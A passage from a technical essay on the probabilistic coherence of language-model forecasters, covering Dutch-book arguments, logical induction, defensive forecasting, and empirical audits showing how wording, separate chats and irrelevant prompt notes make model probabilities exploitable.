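The free tickets can also be on likely events. Twenty coin tosses have 1,048,576 possible outcomes, and the sample contains at most 1,000 of them. A bettor who knows the sample can ask for the probability that the tosses will match none of the stored outcomes. The forecaster answers 0, although the ticket will pay out more than 99.9% of the time. A bettor who doesn't know the sample can discover it with at most 40,000 questions, by asking about the first toss, then the first two, and so on, extending only the sequences with a nonzero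 price.

Any forecaster that is both fast and coherent on all logical combinations has to give away tickets on some possible events, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. Blending the forecaster's sample with a small amount of some distribution that covers every outcome doesn't avoid this. The forecaster would then have a positive price for every possible event and a zero price for every impossible one, so it would again have to solve satisfiability.

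In the mid-1950s, Abner Shimony and John Kemeny criticized ordinary coherence for allowing this kind of bet. Their stronger condition, strict coherence, requires that any set of bets that could lose the forecaster money could also make it money, as Flaminio describes in *Three characterizations of strict coherence on infinite-valued events*. Kemeny called this "strict fairness", according to *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968). A free ticket fails the test because the forecaster can lose $1 on it but can't gain anything.

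The coherent answers for an event and its negation form a line. Every point on it is strictly coherent except the two ends, where the forecaster is certain of one outcome. More generally, strict coherence requires a distribution that gives every possible outcome a positive probability. In *Strict Coherence on Many-Valued Events*, Flaminio, Hosni and Montagna prove a version of this for events that can be partly true.

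Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires this much. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) gives the argument based on free tickets, under the name "almost-Dutch book". Hájek argues in *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* that the requirement is untenable. One difficulty is that no distribution can give positive probability to every point in a continuous range, such as every exact moment at which a volcano might erupt. A forecaster that answers yes-or-no questions about finitely many events avoids this difficulty but still faces the computational problem.

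### Adversaries limited to a few questions

A forecaster that can't be safe from every adversary might still be safe from limited ones. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) ranks adversaries by k, the largest number of linked questions they can combine in one book of bets. With k = 2, an adversary can trade an event against its negation, or one wording of a question against another. With k = 3, the adversary can also combine a conjunction with its two parts, or use a chain such as "A is longer than B", "B is longer than C" and "A is longer than C".

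The forecaster's score at each level k is the largest arbitrage profit that such a bettor can make from any one group of questions. This profit never falls as k increases, and it equals the full arbitrage profit once k is large enough to cover every question.

Low levels are much easier to check. For any fixed k, an auditor can run the linear program on each small group separately, and the total time grows only as a power of the number of questions. This can still take a lot of work, since a thousand questions contain about 500,000 pairs, 166 million groups of three and more than a quadrillion groups of six, although the auditor can skip groups with no logical link. The auditor also has to know how the questions in each group are related, as Dragonevskiy's result assumes. Without that knowledge, even k = 1 can be hard, as in the question about the two primes.

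A forecaster can be coherent on every set of questions of a given size and incoherent on a set with one more question. Any five of the six answers about the doctor's patients are coherent, so a bettor needs all six to guarantee a profit. Or suppose that exactly one of 20 candidates will win and the forecaster gives each of them a probability of 0.052. Any 19 of these answers add up to 0.988 and are coherent. But a bettor who sells the forecaster a ticket on each of the 20 candidates, with the winner's ticket worth $1, collects $1.04 and pays out $1.

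Dragonevskiy proposes k as a measure of how well a model understands the words in the questions. Dragonevskiy also predicts that training a model against bettors at one level will make it coherent on new questions at that level but not above it. The paper's training runs only partly confirm this prediction.

A high level on this scale doesn't mean a forecaster knows anything. Dragonevskiy concedes that answering 0.5 to everything is empty but calls it coherent, which is true only on some groups of questions, including the kinds that Dragonevskiy tests. If a forecaster gives 0.5 to "A", to "A and B" and to "A but not B", a bettor can buy a ticket on "A" for $0.50, sell tickets on the other two for $1 in total, and keep $0.50 whatever happens. A forecaster that is certain of a single outcome is a better example of coherence without knowledge, since it passes at every level.

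### Training on authors who disagree

Some incoherence may come from how developers train language models, regardless of limits on computation. Dragonevskiy proves this for a simple case. In that case, half of the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and writes formally 70% of the time, and half comes from an author who denies the claim and writes formally 30% of the time. A formal passage therefore has a 70% chance of coming from the author who asserts the claim, so a model trained to predict this text as well as possible will give the claim a probability of 0.7 in a formal context and 0.3 in an informal one.

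The model's answers are coherent within each style but not across styles, where a cross-wording book makes a sure profit of $0.40 per pair of tickets. In general, if each author uses their preferred style with probability (1 + ρ)/2, the two prices are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, and the profit is ρ per pair, or ρ/2 per unit of total stake. More text or a larger model wouldn't help, because this model already predicts the text as well as anything could.

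One objection is that the model is right to use style, because style is evidence about who wrote a passage. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that someone asking the model a question can choose any style, and that choice isn't evidence about whether the claim is true. Training rewards the model only for predicting authors, so it gives the model no incentive to ignore style when someone wants a forecast. A bettor also makes the same profit from the two prices however good the reason for the difference between them.

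The reply is convincing for an adversary, who picks a style because it changes the price. It's less convincing for honest users, since two people who phrase a question differently may not mean the same thing. Dragonevskiy limits the argument to wordings that the model's operator has declared equivalent. The theorem also assumes that the model was trained only to predict text, whereas most forecasting systems use models with much further training. The theorem gives a reason to expect gaps between wordings, and Dragonevskiy measured some in small open models, but it can't predict how large they will be in a deployed forecaster.

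Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, trace another kind of incoherence to negation. They argue that, under minimal conditions, a language model either gives a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to less than 1, or gives different probabilities to logically equivalent sentences. In one of their examples, a sentence has probability 1/4 and its negation has probability 0, so a bettor could buy a $1 bet on each for a total of $0.25 and collect $1. But these are the probabilities the model assigns to sentences as text, and they may differ from the percentage it gives when asked for a forecast.

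### Logical induction

A forecaster that is incoherent today might still avoid losing money forever. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute present an algorithm with such a guarantee for questions of logic and mathematics. Ordinary coherence is too demanding for these questions. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a coherent forecaster must be as sure of this as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even though a sensible forecaster that hadn't computed the digit would give it a probability of 10%.

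A logical inductor is a forecaster that sets new prices every day while a separate process slowly proves theorems. Traders may use any strategy computable in polynomial time, as long as their orders change continuously with the prices. A trader exploits the forecaster if the trader's possible losses are bounded while the possible gains grow without limit. For example, if the forecaster priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy a ticket every day and make 50 cents on each one once the proof arrived.

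The algorithm avoids being exploited by simulating the traders who might exploit it. It works through a list of all the permitted traders, limits how much each can lose, and combines their orders into those of a single firm, giving less weight to traders further down the list. Each day it then searches for prices at which the firm would make almost nothing. Such prices exist because the firm's orders change continuously with prices. If the firm would buy a ticket at a low price and sell it at a high one, then at some price in between it would do neither. A trader who could make unlimited profits would also bring unlimited profits to the firm, so no permitted trader can.

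Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices converge and that the final prices are coherent. The forecaster also learns patterns before it can prove them. For example, if a simple program produces an endless series of theorems with longer and longer proofs, the forecaster will eventually give each new theorem a high price without waiting for its proof.

All this happens only in the long run. On any particular day the prices may be incoherent, and a trader may make a great deal of money, as long as its total winnings have some limit. The limits in the proof are enormous. For the 40th trader on the list, with $1 to lose, the limit is several trillion dollars.

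No one can compute in general how long the forecaster will take to price a theorem close to $1, because that would let them determine whether any given statement has a proof, which is impossible. The guarantee also doesn't cover a trader with more computing power than the rules allow. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

### Calibration against any opponent

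Other guarantees hold even if an opponent controls what happens in the world. Suppose the opponent sees each forecast, then makes the event happen if the forecast is below 50% and prevents it otherwise. No forecaster can be calibrated against this opponent, because events happen exactly when the forecaster considers them unlikely.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can choose its answers partly at random and be calibrated in the long run, whatever outcomes an opponent chooses. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and its whole history, but must choose each outcome before seeing the forecaster's random choice.

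A simple later version of the method uses only whole percentages and keeps a record for each one. Events can't happen less often than a 0% forecast or more often than a 100% forecast. So unless the record for some percentage is exactly accurate, events must have happened more often than forecast at one percentage and less often than forecast at the next one up. The forecaster picks randomly between those two percentages, so the new errors tend to cancel the old ones whatever the opponent does. Vovk (2007) notes in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* that Sham Kakade and Foster found that some of these results need very little randomness.

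In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005) do without randomness by changing the order of play. A bettor first announces how many tickets they would buy or sell at each possible price, and this number must change continuously with the price. The forecaster then picks its probability, and after that the event either happens or doesn't.

If the bettor would buy below 40 cents and sell above it, the forecaster answers 40% and no trade takes place. If the bettor would buy at any price, the forecaster answers 100%, and the bettor pays $1 for a ticket that can't return more than $1. If the bettor would sell at any price, the forecaster answers 0% and pays nothing for the tickets. The bettor therefore never gains. *Predictions as statements and decisions* includes a general version of this result, which Akimichi Takemura first obtained in 2004. To become calibrated, the forecaster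 plays against an imaginary bettor who bets that the forecaster's past errors will continue. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes the resulting predictions as coming from correcting past mistakes rather than from foretelling the future.

Real bettors don't have to announce their plans. They can wait for the forecaster's answer and then use whatever they know to decide what to trade. If it rains every second day, a forecaster that always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated but loses every bet to anyone who notices the pattern. Its developers could protect it by adding this bettor to its imaginary opponents, but they would have to think of the pattern first.

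Answers to linked questions can still be incoherent. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the method to questions with more than two outcomes, and a forecaster that gives a probability distribution over all the outcomes is automatically coherent. But for 40 linked yes-or-no questions, that distribution covers about a trillion outcomes, which brings back the original computational problem.

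All of these calibration methods also require the forecaster to learn how earlier events turned out so it can correct its errors. A fixed language model that answers a hundred questions about next year, each in a fresh session, gets no such feedback between answers.

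## Audits on sampled questions

How often a real language model gives incoherent answers to ordinary questions, and how large the errors are, can't be worked out from theory. Researchers have mostly studied this by writing a sample of linked questions, asking a model to answer them, and counting how often the answers break a required relation. They don't have to wait to see how the events turn out, because answers that break such a relation can't all be right.

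### Early tests on GPT-4

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) put 380 forecasting questions to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, with 1,220 variants in total. For 175 of the questions, they also asked the negation. For example, they asked whether women will hold more than half of the US Senate in 2035, and whether women will hold half or less. For another 104, they asked three paraphrases. Fifty questions were about quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-meter world record, which can't be slower in 2040 than in 2025.

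The last 51 tested Bayes' rule. The probability of A given B times the probability of B must equal the probability of B given A times the probability of A, because both products are the probability that A and B happen.

Fluri and colleagues scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if the score was above 0.2. For negations and paraphrases, that means a gap of more than 20 percentage points. These are the shares of questions with a strong violation:

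| Relation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One-way trend | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on the first three relations but only a little better on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues take this as a hint that complicated checks may keep finding failures as models improve. The 58.8% for Bayes' rule isn't comparable with the figures above it, because its score is the square root of the difference between the two products. A difference of just over 0.04 therefore counts as a strong violation, while a negation has to be off by 0.20.

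Randomness explains only a small part of these results. In a repeat of the paraphrase test that asked the identical question four times, randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations. The main figures also use the median of several answers to each question, which removes some variation that a bettor could have exploited.

In another test, GPT-4 was told to write out the opposite question and answer both together. The rate of strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on negations but didn't fall on paraphrases or Bayes' rule, so a good result on one relation is weak evidence about the others.

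### Ten relations on one scale

Paleka and colleagues later built a much larger benchmark. They started from 242 questions on the platforms Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. All the questions resolved in the summer of 2024, after the tested models' training data ended.

GPT-4o then turned these into sets of linked questions, each with its own detailed rules for deciding the outcome. A second request to a language model removed sets that lacked the intended relation, such as those with a "negation" whose rules didn't exactly reverse the original ones. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o write out the linked questions because they worried that an unnatural format, such as a list of the original questions with a logical operator added, might itself change how a model answers.

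They put each question to the forecaster separately and scored each set by the profit a bettor could guarantee against a logarithmic market maker with a $1 subsidy. Unlike the earlier scores, this puts all the relations on the same scale. The table shows the ten relations and how often o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed them. Pr stands for the forecaster's answer.

| Check | What the answers must satisfy | Failures, platform questions | Failures, news questions |
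|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Pr(A) + Pr(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | Pr(A) = Pr(A reworded) | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), where A implies B | 27% | 18% |
| And | Pr(A and B) is at most the smaller of Pr(A) and Pr(B), and at least Pr(A) + Pr(B) − 1 | 24% | 23% |
| Or | Pr(A or B) is at least the larger of Pr(A) and Pr(B), and at most their sum | 48% | 48% |
| And-or | Pr(A) + Pr(B) = Pr(A or B) + Pr(A and B) | 65% | 57% |
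| But | Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B but not A) | 60% | 63% |
| Conditional | Pr(A) × Pr(B given A) = Pr(A and B) | 41% | 66% |
| Double conditional | Pr(A) × Pr(B given A) × Pr(C given A and B) = Pr(A and B and C) | 30% | 54% |
| Expected evidence | Pr(A) = Pr(A given B) × Pr(B) + Pr(A given not B) × (1 − Pr(B)) | 47% | 45% |

A set fails if the guaranteed profit reaches 0.01, as it does for answers of 0.5 and 0.6 to an event and its negation.

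A bettor who picked an event at random and asked o1-mini about it in two ways would have found a theoretical profit more than half the time. The average profit on negations of platform questions was 0.07, about what answers of 0.5 and 0.75 to a question and its negation would give. The failure rates for "consequence" and "and" are low partly because these relations allow a range of answers, while negation requires the two probabilities to sum to exactly 1.

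Paleka and colleagues used a second measure that allows for noise. It compares the answers with those of a hypothetical forecaster that estimates each probability from a fresh sample of 400 simulated outcomes. Chance makes such a forecaster slightly incoherent, so a set of answers fails only if it is more incoherent than chance would usually explain. By this measure o1-mini did slightly worse, failing 61% of the negations of platform questions and 79% of the "but" sets.

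However, the number 400 is a choice, not an estimate of how much o1-mini's answers vary across repeats of the same question, so these results don't separate noise from stable disagreement between linked answers. That distinction matters to a developer trying to fix the model, but a bettor can trade on either.

### The pairs that the filter removes

Most of the ten relations combine two or more unrelated questions, and most random combinations are strange. The example that Paleka and colleagues give is whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030, given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows 40% by 2040. To avoid such questions, they asked a language model to rate how relevant the questions in each of 2,000 possible combinations were to one another, and kept the top 200 for each check. (They report results on 300 sets per check for the news questions, so they presumably used a different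 cutoff there.)

Fluri and colleagues made a similar choice by hand. For Bayes' rule, they picked events that were neither independent nor obviously connected, so that the conditional questions would look natural.

This makes sense if the aim is to predict how a forecaster will do on questions that people actually ask. But the failure rates then describe typical questions, and a bettor can choose other questions. The 242 platform questions alone can form 29,161 pairs, and a sample of 200 covers about 0.7% of them. The same questions can form more than two million sets of three.

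It isn't clear that forecasters do worse on the discarded combinations. Paleka and colleagues don't report results for these, so finding out would require testing them. If two events are unrelated, a conditional question about them has an easy answer, because the condition doesn't change the probability. A model might get this right every time, or it might assume that nobody would mention Sri Lankan rice without a reason and change its answer.

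The filter also doesn't remove every odd question. One finished set shown in the paper includes the question of whether the space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027, given that the Democrats win the House of Representatives in 2026.

A bettor seeking a guaranteed profit would want to copy the step that rejects faulty sets of questions, because they have to be as careful about logic as the auditors. But they don't have to care whether the questions are relevant to each other.

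### Consistency as a stand-in for accuracy

Paleka and colleagues wanted to use consistency to judge forecasts about the distant future before the outcomes are known, and they released 3,000 sets of questions that resolve by 2028. Consistency is useful for this only if consistent forecasters tend to be accurate. To test that, they took questions with known outcomes and compared each forecaster's Brier score with the average profit per check that someone could guarantee by betting against that forecaster. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

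On platform questions, the correlation between forecasters' consistency and accuracy was 0.92 for the conditional check, 0.78 for the double conditional, and only 0.14 for "or". On news questions, it was 0.71 for the conditional check and −0.36 for negation, so forecasters with more consistent negations were, if anything, less accurate. For all ten checks together, the correlation was 0.62 on platform questions and 0.49 on news questions.

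I wouldn't put much weight on any single one of these numbers.

The correlations come from at most 14 forecasters, several of which are the same model with a different prompt. With so few forecasters, a correlation of −0.36 could easily be due to chance, and 0.92 is the highest of 40 correlations that Paleka and colleagues computed across checks, question sets and measures. Error rates on MMLU, a general exam for language models, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, not much lower than the correlations for the ten checks together. Paleka and colleagues accept that part of the correlation arises because better models are better at both tasks.

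Even a perfect correlation between consistency and accuracy would only help rank forecasters by their averages, and wouldn't limit how much a bettor could win from the best of them. The correlation can also fail to hold when someone aims for consistency directly. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusts its answers to fit one consistency check, and it didn't reliably become more accurate.

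### Separate chats and shared chats

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested how much of the incoherence comes from asking each question in a new chat. They based 30 scenarios on questions from ForecastBench: ten events with their negations, ten pairs of equivalent wordings, and ten series of six nested events. One series asked whether Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbass at the end of October 2026, then at least 75%, and so on up to 95%. Three models answered every scenario twice, once with a new chat for each question and once in a single chat.

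When the models answered the questions in separate chats, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and relation. In a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, Google's smaller open model. The third model, Qwen 2.5 32B, also improved markedly.

Some of the errors in separate chats were large. Gemini gave a 60% chance to Russia controlling at least 70% of the Donbass, and an 80% chance to Russia controlling at least 75% of it. A bettor could buy a ticket paying $1 on the first outcome for $0.60, sell one on the second for $0.80 and keep $0.20 whatever happened, plus another dollar if the share ended up between the two thresholds. Gemini also gave a 35% chance to China blockading or quarantining Taiwan before September 2026, and an 88% chance to China not doing so.

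Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the basic rules of probability, but give inconsistent probabilities because nothing is shared between chats. That seems right, but a bettor can still exploit the inconsistencies by opening as many chats as they like.

Coherence within each chat may not protect a forecaster either. In separate chats, Gemini gave a 50% chance to a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election and a 55% chance to someone else winning. Suppose it instead answers both questions in each chat and makes the two probabilities add up to 1. It then gives the Democrat 50% in a chat that starts with the first question and 45% in a chat that starts with the second. Each chat is coherent, but the bettor can buy a bet on the Democrat at 45% in one and sell it at 50% in the other.

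But the headline rate probably overstates how inconsistent the forecasters are. Filbry and colleagues count any gap as a violation, even a single percentage point, and they used a setting that makes answers vary at random but didn't report how much. A series of six nested events also contains 15 pairs, and the whole series fails if one pair is in the wrong order.

At least one pair of wordings isn't equivalent, either. It asks whether federal courts will "block" certain restrictions on mail-in ballots, and whether they will "strike down" those restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so a careful forecaster could give the first a higher probability. (Gemini gave it a lower one, 30% against 35%, which is harder to defend.)

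### An audit that measures the noise

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) measured how much answers vary by chance. They audited Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers questions about a text with a probability instead of words. Customers use these probabilities to automate decisions, such as whether to flag a claim or pass a case to a human.

Each of the audit's 160 items has exactly one correct label out of three, for example whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. None of the items involves future events. For each label, Li and colleagues asked whether it applies, whether it doesn't apply, and whether one of the other two applies. They also asked once per item which of the three is correct.

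Over 480 pairs, the sum of Jev's probabilities for a label and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Chance variation between identical requests would explain only about 0.013 of that, so most of the incoherence is stable and a bettor could rely on it.

Jev did worse on the three labels. Its separate probabilities for them added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. If Jev traded at those prices, a bettor could sell it a ticket on every label of every item, each paying $1 if the label was correct, and make an average of $0.14 per item without looking at the prices first. When Li and colleagues asked which label was correct, Jev's three probabilities always added up to 1, but they differed from its yes-or-no probabilities for the same labels by 0.09 on average. A bettor could exploit that gap by buying a ticket on a label at the lower of its two prices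 and selling it back at the higher.

Jev's average error on negations stayed at 0.064 when all ten questions were put in one request, so sending questions together apparently isn't enough to reduce it. In the single chats of Filbry and colleagues, by contrast, the model could read its previous answers before giving the next one.

Li and colleagues gave the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model from August 2026. When they asked it to state its probabilities, its error exceeded 0.1 on 11.9% of the negation pairs, compared with 19.0% for Jev. Yet its average error was 0.122, almost twice Jev's, because its large errors were much larger. An auditor who counted errors above 0.1 would therefore rate Qwen as safer than Jev, even though a bettor who traded on every pair would earn more from Qwen.

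The result also depends on how the operator extracts a probability. Li and colleagues read it from the likelihood that Qwen's first word would be "yes" or "no", instead of asking for a number. The average error rose to 0.293, and in 196 of the 480 pairs the model rejected both the statement and its negation. You may therefore learn little about one version of a system by auditing another version built on the same model.

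### When calibration improves

Developers already work on calibration, and Matta and colleagues tested whether this also makes models coherent. They used factual questions, where the probability is the model's confidence that its own answer is correct. Some questions take two steps, such as asking where the director of a certain film was born. An easier version names the director. Confidence shouldn't be higher on the full question than on the easier one, because answering the full question correctly includes getting the second step right.

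A Qwen model answered each question 16 times, and the share of answers that agreed was used as an estimate of its confidence. On 31% of the two-step questions, confidence was higher for the harder version. Some of these reversals must be due to chance, since a share based on 16 answers can easily be off by 12 percentage points. The model also never quoted these shares to anyone as prices for bets.

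When the model was asked directly for its confidence, the rate fell to 4.9%, but only because the model was almost always close to certain. Its confidences in different answers to the same question therefore added up to about 6 on average, although at most one answer could be right. A bettor who sold the model a $1 ticket on each answer, priced at its confidence in that answer, would collect about $6 on average and pay out at most $1.

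Matta and colleagues report in their abstract that common ways of improving calibration leave structural violations unchanged, but their detailed results are more mixed. Telling Llama 3 8B to think step by step cut its calibration error by 22% and its error on conjunctions by 41%, while its sensitivity to wording barely changed. A version of Llama 3.1 70B with extra training on human feedback had a somewhat lower calibration error than the original, but its error on conjunctions was 15% higher.

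These comparisons used only 200 questions per task. They suggest that calibration and coherence can improve together or separately, so a developer who has improved calibration still has to test coherence.

### From the average to the worst question

Newer models may fail less often than o1-mini did. None of the general-purpose models in these audits is among the strongest of late 2026, and Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its complement added up almost exactly to 1. As answers to typical questions improve, a bettor has more reason to look for unusual ones, and auditing a random sample provides less protection than it might seem to.

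Suppose an auditor draws 500 pairs at random from the 499,500 that 1,000 questions can form, and finds no failures. The auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of all the pairs fail. Almost 3,000 pairs could still fail within that bound, and the sample gives no information about how severe those failures would be.

The average error still limits what a moderately selective bettor can gain. Errors can't be negative, so the average error on any 1% of the pairs is at most 100 times the overall average. If the overall average is 0.002, a bettor who always trades on the worst 1% can't average more than 0.2 per pair. The earlier example of 1,000 pairs with 10 bad ones reaches this limit exactly. For a bettor who can pick the single worst of 499,500 pairs, the limit is too high to be useful.

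Choosing which questions to bet on can be easy. Where Jev gave a label a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, its average error on the negation was 0.142, more than twice its overall average. Where its answer was within 0.1 of 0 or 1, the average error was only 0.018. Without understanding the text, a bettor could ask one question and then ask its negation only if the first answer was near 50%.

These limits apply only to questions from the population that the auditor sampled. They don't cover the combinations that Paleka and colleagues filtered out, or wordings that no auditor thought to include. Fluri and colleagues warn that finding no violations doesn't prove there are none. In their tests of chess programs, a deliberate search found many more large errors than random sampling did.

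## Experiments that vary the wording and the links between events

An audit measures the failure rate for one way of asking, but a bettor can choose among many and wants to know which ones raise that rate. To find them, Andrews and Sarkar kept the events fixed and changed one part of the prompt at a time. They measured arbitrage profit, which Andrews had proposed for testing language models in an earlier theoretical paper, *Revealed Rationality* (2026).

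### Fourteen questions about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar picked 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two random stocks for each, which gave them 100 "stock-days". For each stock-day, they gave a model the stock's last 60 daily returns, measured in standard deviations, but not the company's name, and asked it to forecast the next day's return.

Four ranges cover every possible return: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or more. An event is any one, two or three of these ranges, so there are 14 events. The model answered each question in a separate session.

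Most of the experiments use GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released ten days before the sample period began, so its training data can't include the outcomes. Its mean arbitrage profit was 0.0021, so a bettor who staked $1,000 on each stock-day would make about $2 on average, whatever the market did. Rounding explains almost none of this profit, because the model gave its answers to four decimal places.

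The earlier example with answers of 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 comes from this experiment. Its profit of 0.0111 was about five times the average.

Cases this bad were rare. The profit reached 0.01 on only 6 of the 100 stock-days and 0.005 on only 15. A bettor could skip the other 85 and still make at least half of the total profit.

The other 14 models were less coherent, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The worst was Mistral Small 3.2, with a mean profit of 0.199, nearly 100 times that of GPT-OSS-120B. A forecaster that answered 0.5 to all 14 questions would have an arbitrage profit of 0.25, because a bettor could sell it a $1 ticket on each of the four ranges for $2 in total and pay out only $1. Andrews and Sarkar left each model on its provider's default reasoning setting, so the ranking may partly reflect differences in those settings.

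The models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, partly because nobody can predict tomorrow's stock return very well. If the scaled returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster that knew the distribution exactly would still score about 0.205 on these questions, and one that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. Accuracy might vary more between models in a field with more predictable outcomes. The more coherent models still tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy.

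### Questions that complete a sum

Andrews and Sarkar next showed GPT-OSS-120B two stocks at once. It answered the 14 questions about each stock, plus 16 joint questions, such as whether stock A would land between 0 and 1 while stock B fell below −1. Adding the joint questions raised the mean arbitrage profit by 0.0024, more than the entire profit in the one-stock test. Without the joint questions, a second stock only lets the bettor choose the worse-priced of the two, because any coherent prices for A are compatible with any coherent prices for B.

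Questions that linked several days also raised the profit. But those prompts told the model to think about a longer period, and this alone changed its answers about the next day. Oddly, those next-day answers were more coherent when the prompt mentioned three days than when it mentioned two. Comparisons between periods of different lengths are therefore weak evidence about the effect of links.

Extra questions can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets with eight questions each. Four questions in each set asked for the probability of each range for stock A. In a "linked" set, the other four split one of A's ranges according to where B landed. In a "dispersed" set, each of the other four covered one such piece of a different range.

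Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.35 to A landing between 0 and 1, and probabilities of 0.06, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.06 to A landing there while B lands in each of its four ranges. None of the four looks wrong next to 0.35, but they add up to 0.38. A bettor can buy the bet on A for $0.35, sell the four narrower bets for $0.38 and keep $0.03. In a dispersed set, the narrower bets never add up to a whole, so the bettor can't make this trade.

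The mean profit was higher for linked sets by 0.0010 with two stocks and by 0.0021 with two days. The difference may be larger for days partly because a range in the two-day sets splits into only two pieces. The book then needs three tickets instead of five, so the same pricing error yields more profit per unit of stake.

An auditor who leaves one term of a sum out of the test set can therefore miss an inconsistency that the bettor finds by asking one more question.

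### Coffee, headlines and phone batteries

In another experiment, the prompt included one of seven short notes from the person asking for the forecast. Andrews and Sarkar list six that significantly raised incoherence, including remarks about having had coffee that morning, being scared about the stock, and having a phone battery at 70%. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and from one in which the person admits knowing little about forecasting but has a gut feeling that the probability is around 70%. Irrelevant details could raise the arbitrage profit about tenfold.

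Each note made the answers contradict one another, even though it was the same in all 14 questions. The effect of the gut feeling is easy to explain. Suppose a model would give an event 0.40 and its negation 0.60, and the note pulls each answer a tenth of the way toward 0.70. The answers become 0.43 and 0.61, which add up to 1.04. It's harder to see why coffee would matter. Andrews and Sarkar accept that optimism might be evidence about the stock, but a forecaster that used this evidence should still give consistent answers.

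An adversary would vary the note. They could make a cross-wording book by asking about an event once with a note that gives a gut feeling of 70% and once with a note that gives 10%. Andrews and Sarkar computed the profit for each note separately and never traded one note's prices against another's. A bettor free to mix the notes would earn at least as much as they report, and probably more.

How far an irrelevant number moves an answer depends greatly on the model. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) asked models for factual quantities after showing them a number that supposedly came from a random-number generator. The number was either 1.5 times the right answer or the right answer divided by 1.5. Switching from the low number to the high one moved the estimates of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by about 95% of the distance between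 the two numbers on a logarithmic scale. GPT-OSS-120B's estimates moved by about 4%, and those of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also barely moved.

The 4% means that the high number produced an estimate about 3% above the one produced by the low number. This is compatible with the tenfold increases in the stock experiment, because GPT-OSS-120B was so coherent to begin with that errors of a few percent could multiply the arbitrage profit from its forecasts. GPT-6.1 Sol's resistance is less reassuring than it looks, because a trial run had shown that it had already learned many of the answers, which isn't possible for questions about next year.

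Useful information could also reduce coherence. GPT-OSS-120B became slightly less coherent when the prompt named the company, and much less coherent when it also included a news headline about the company. Perhaps the model evaluates the headline separately in each session and produces a different result each time, though Andrews and Sarkar didn't test this.

They also told the model to count how many of the 60 returns fall in each range, start from those proportions, and then apply judgment. These instructions greatly increased incoherence, but giving the model the finished counts reduced it. Presumably the model counts slightly differently in different sessions. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that sensible instructions will make the answers more consistent, and a user who pastes in a headline and a procedure may be creating inconsistencies that a bettor could exploit.

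### Asking together and asking again

When GPT-OSS-120B got all 14 questions in one query, its arbitrage profit fell almost to zero, to about the level that rounding would produce. Asking about an event together with its complement also helped. Pairing events without such a close link made things worse, so grouping questions isn't enough in itself. (In the audit by Filbry and colleagues, too, a shared chat removed most of the inconsistency.)

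Newer models also answer differently when the questions come separately. Jhang wrote 20 character sketches, including one of a keen birdwatcher called Tomasz, and asked how probable an unlikely fact was, such as Tomasz being a truck driver, both alone and combined with a likely fact, such as him belonging to a birdwatching club. The combination can't be more probable than the unlikely fact alone. Asking in separate calls raised the probability given to the combination, relative to that given to the unlikely fact, by 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The combination's probability could rise by that much and still be the lower of the two, so the result doesn't show that the models usually broke the rule, and Jhang warns against reading it as a change in the number of violations.

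The inconsistencies in the stock experiment were also very stable. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer on all five attempts to 95% of the questions, and averaging the attempts reduced the arbitrage profit only modestly. A bettor can therefore look for mispriced questions in advance and expect the prices to be the same when placing the bet.

### Forecasts that depend on a hidden cause

All the events in the stock experiment come from one short list of ranges. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested a relation that takes more reasoning to see. The probability of an event should equal its average over the possible causes, weighted by how likely each cause is:

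P(X) = Σ P(cause) × P(X given the cause).

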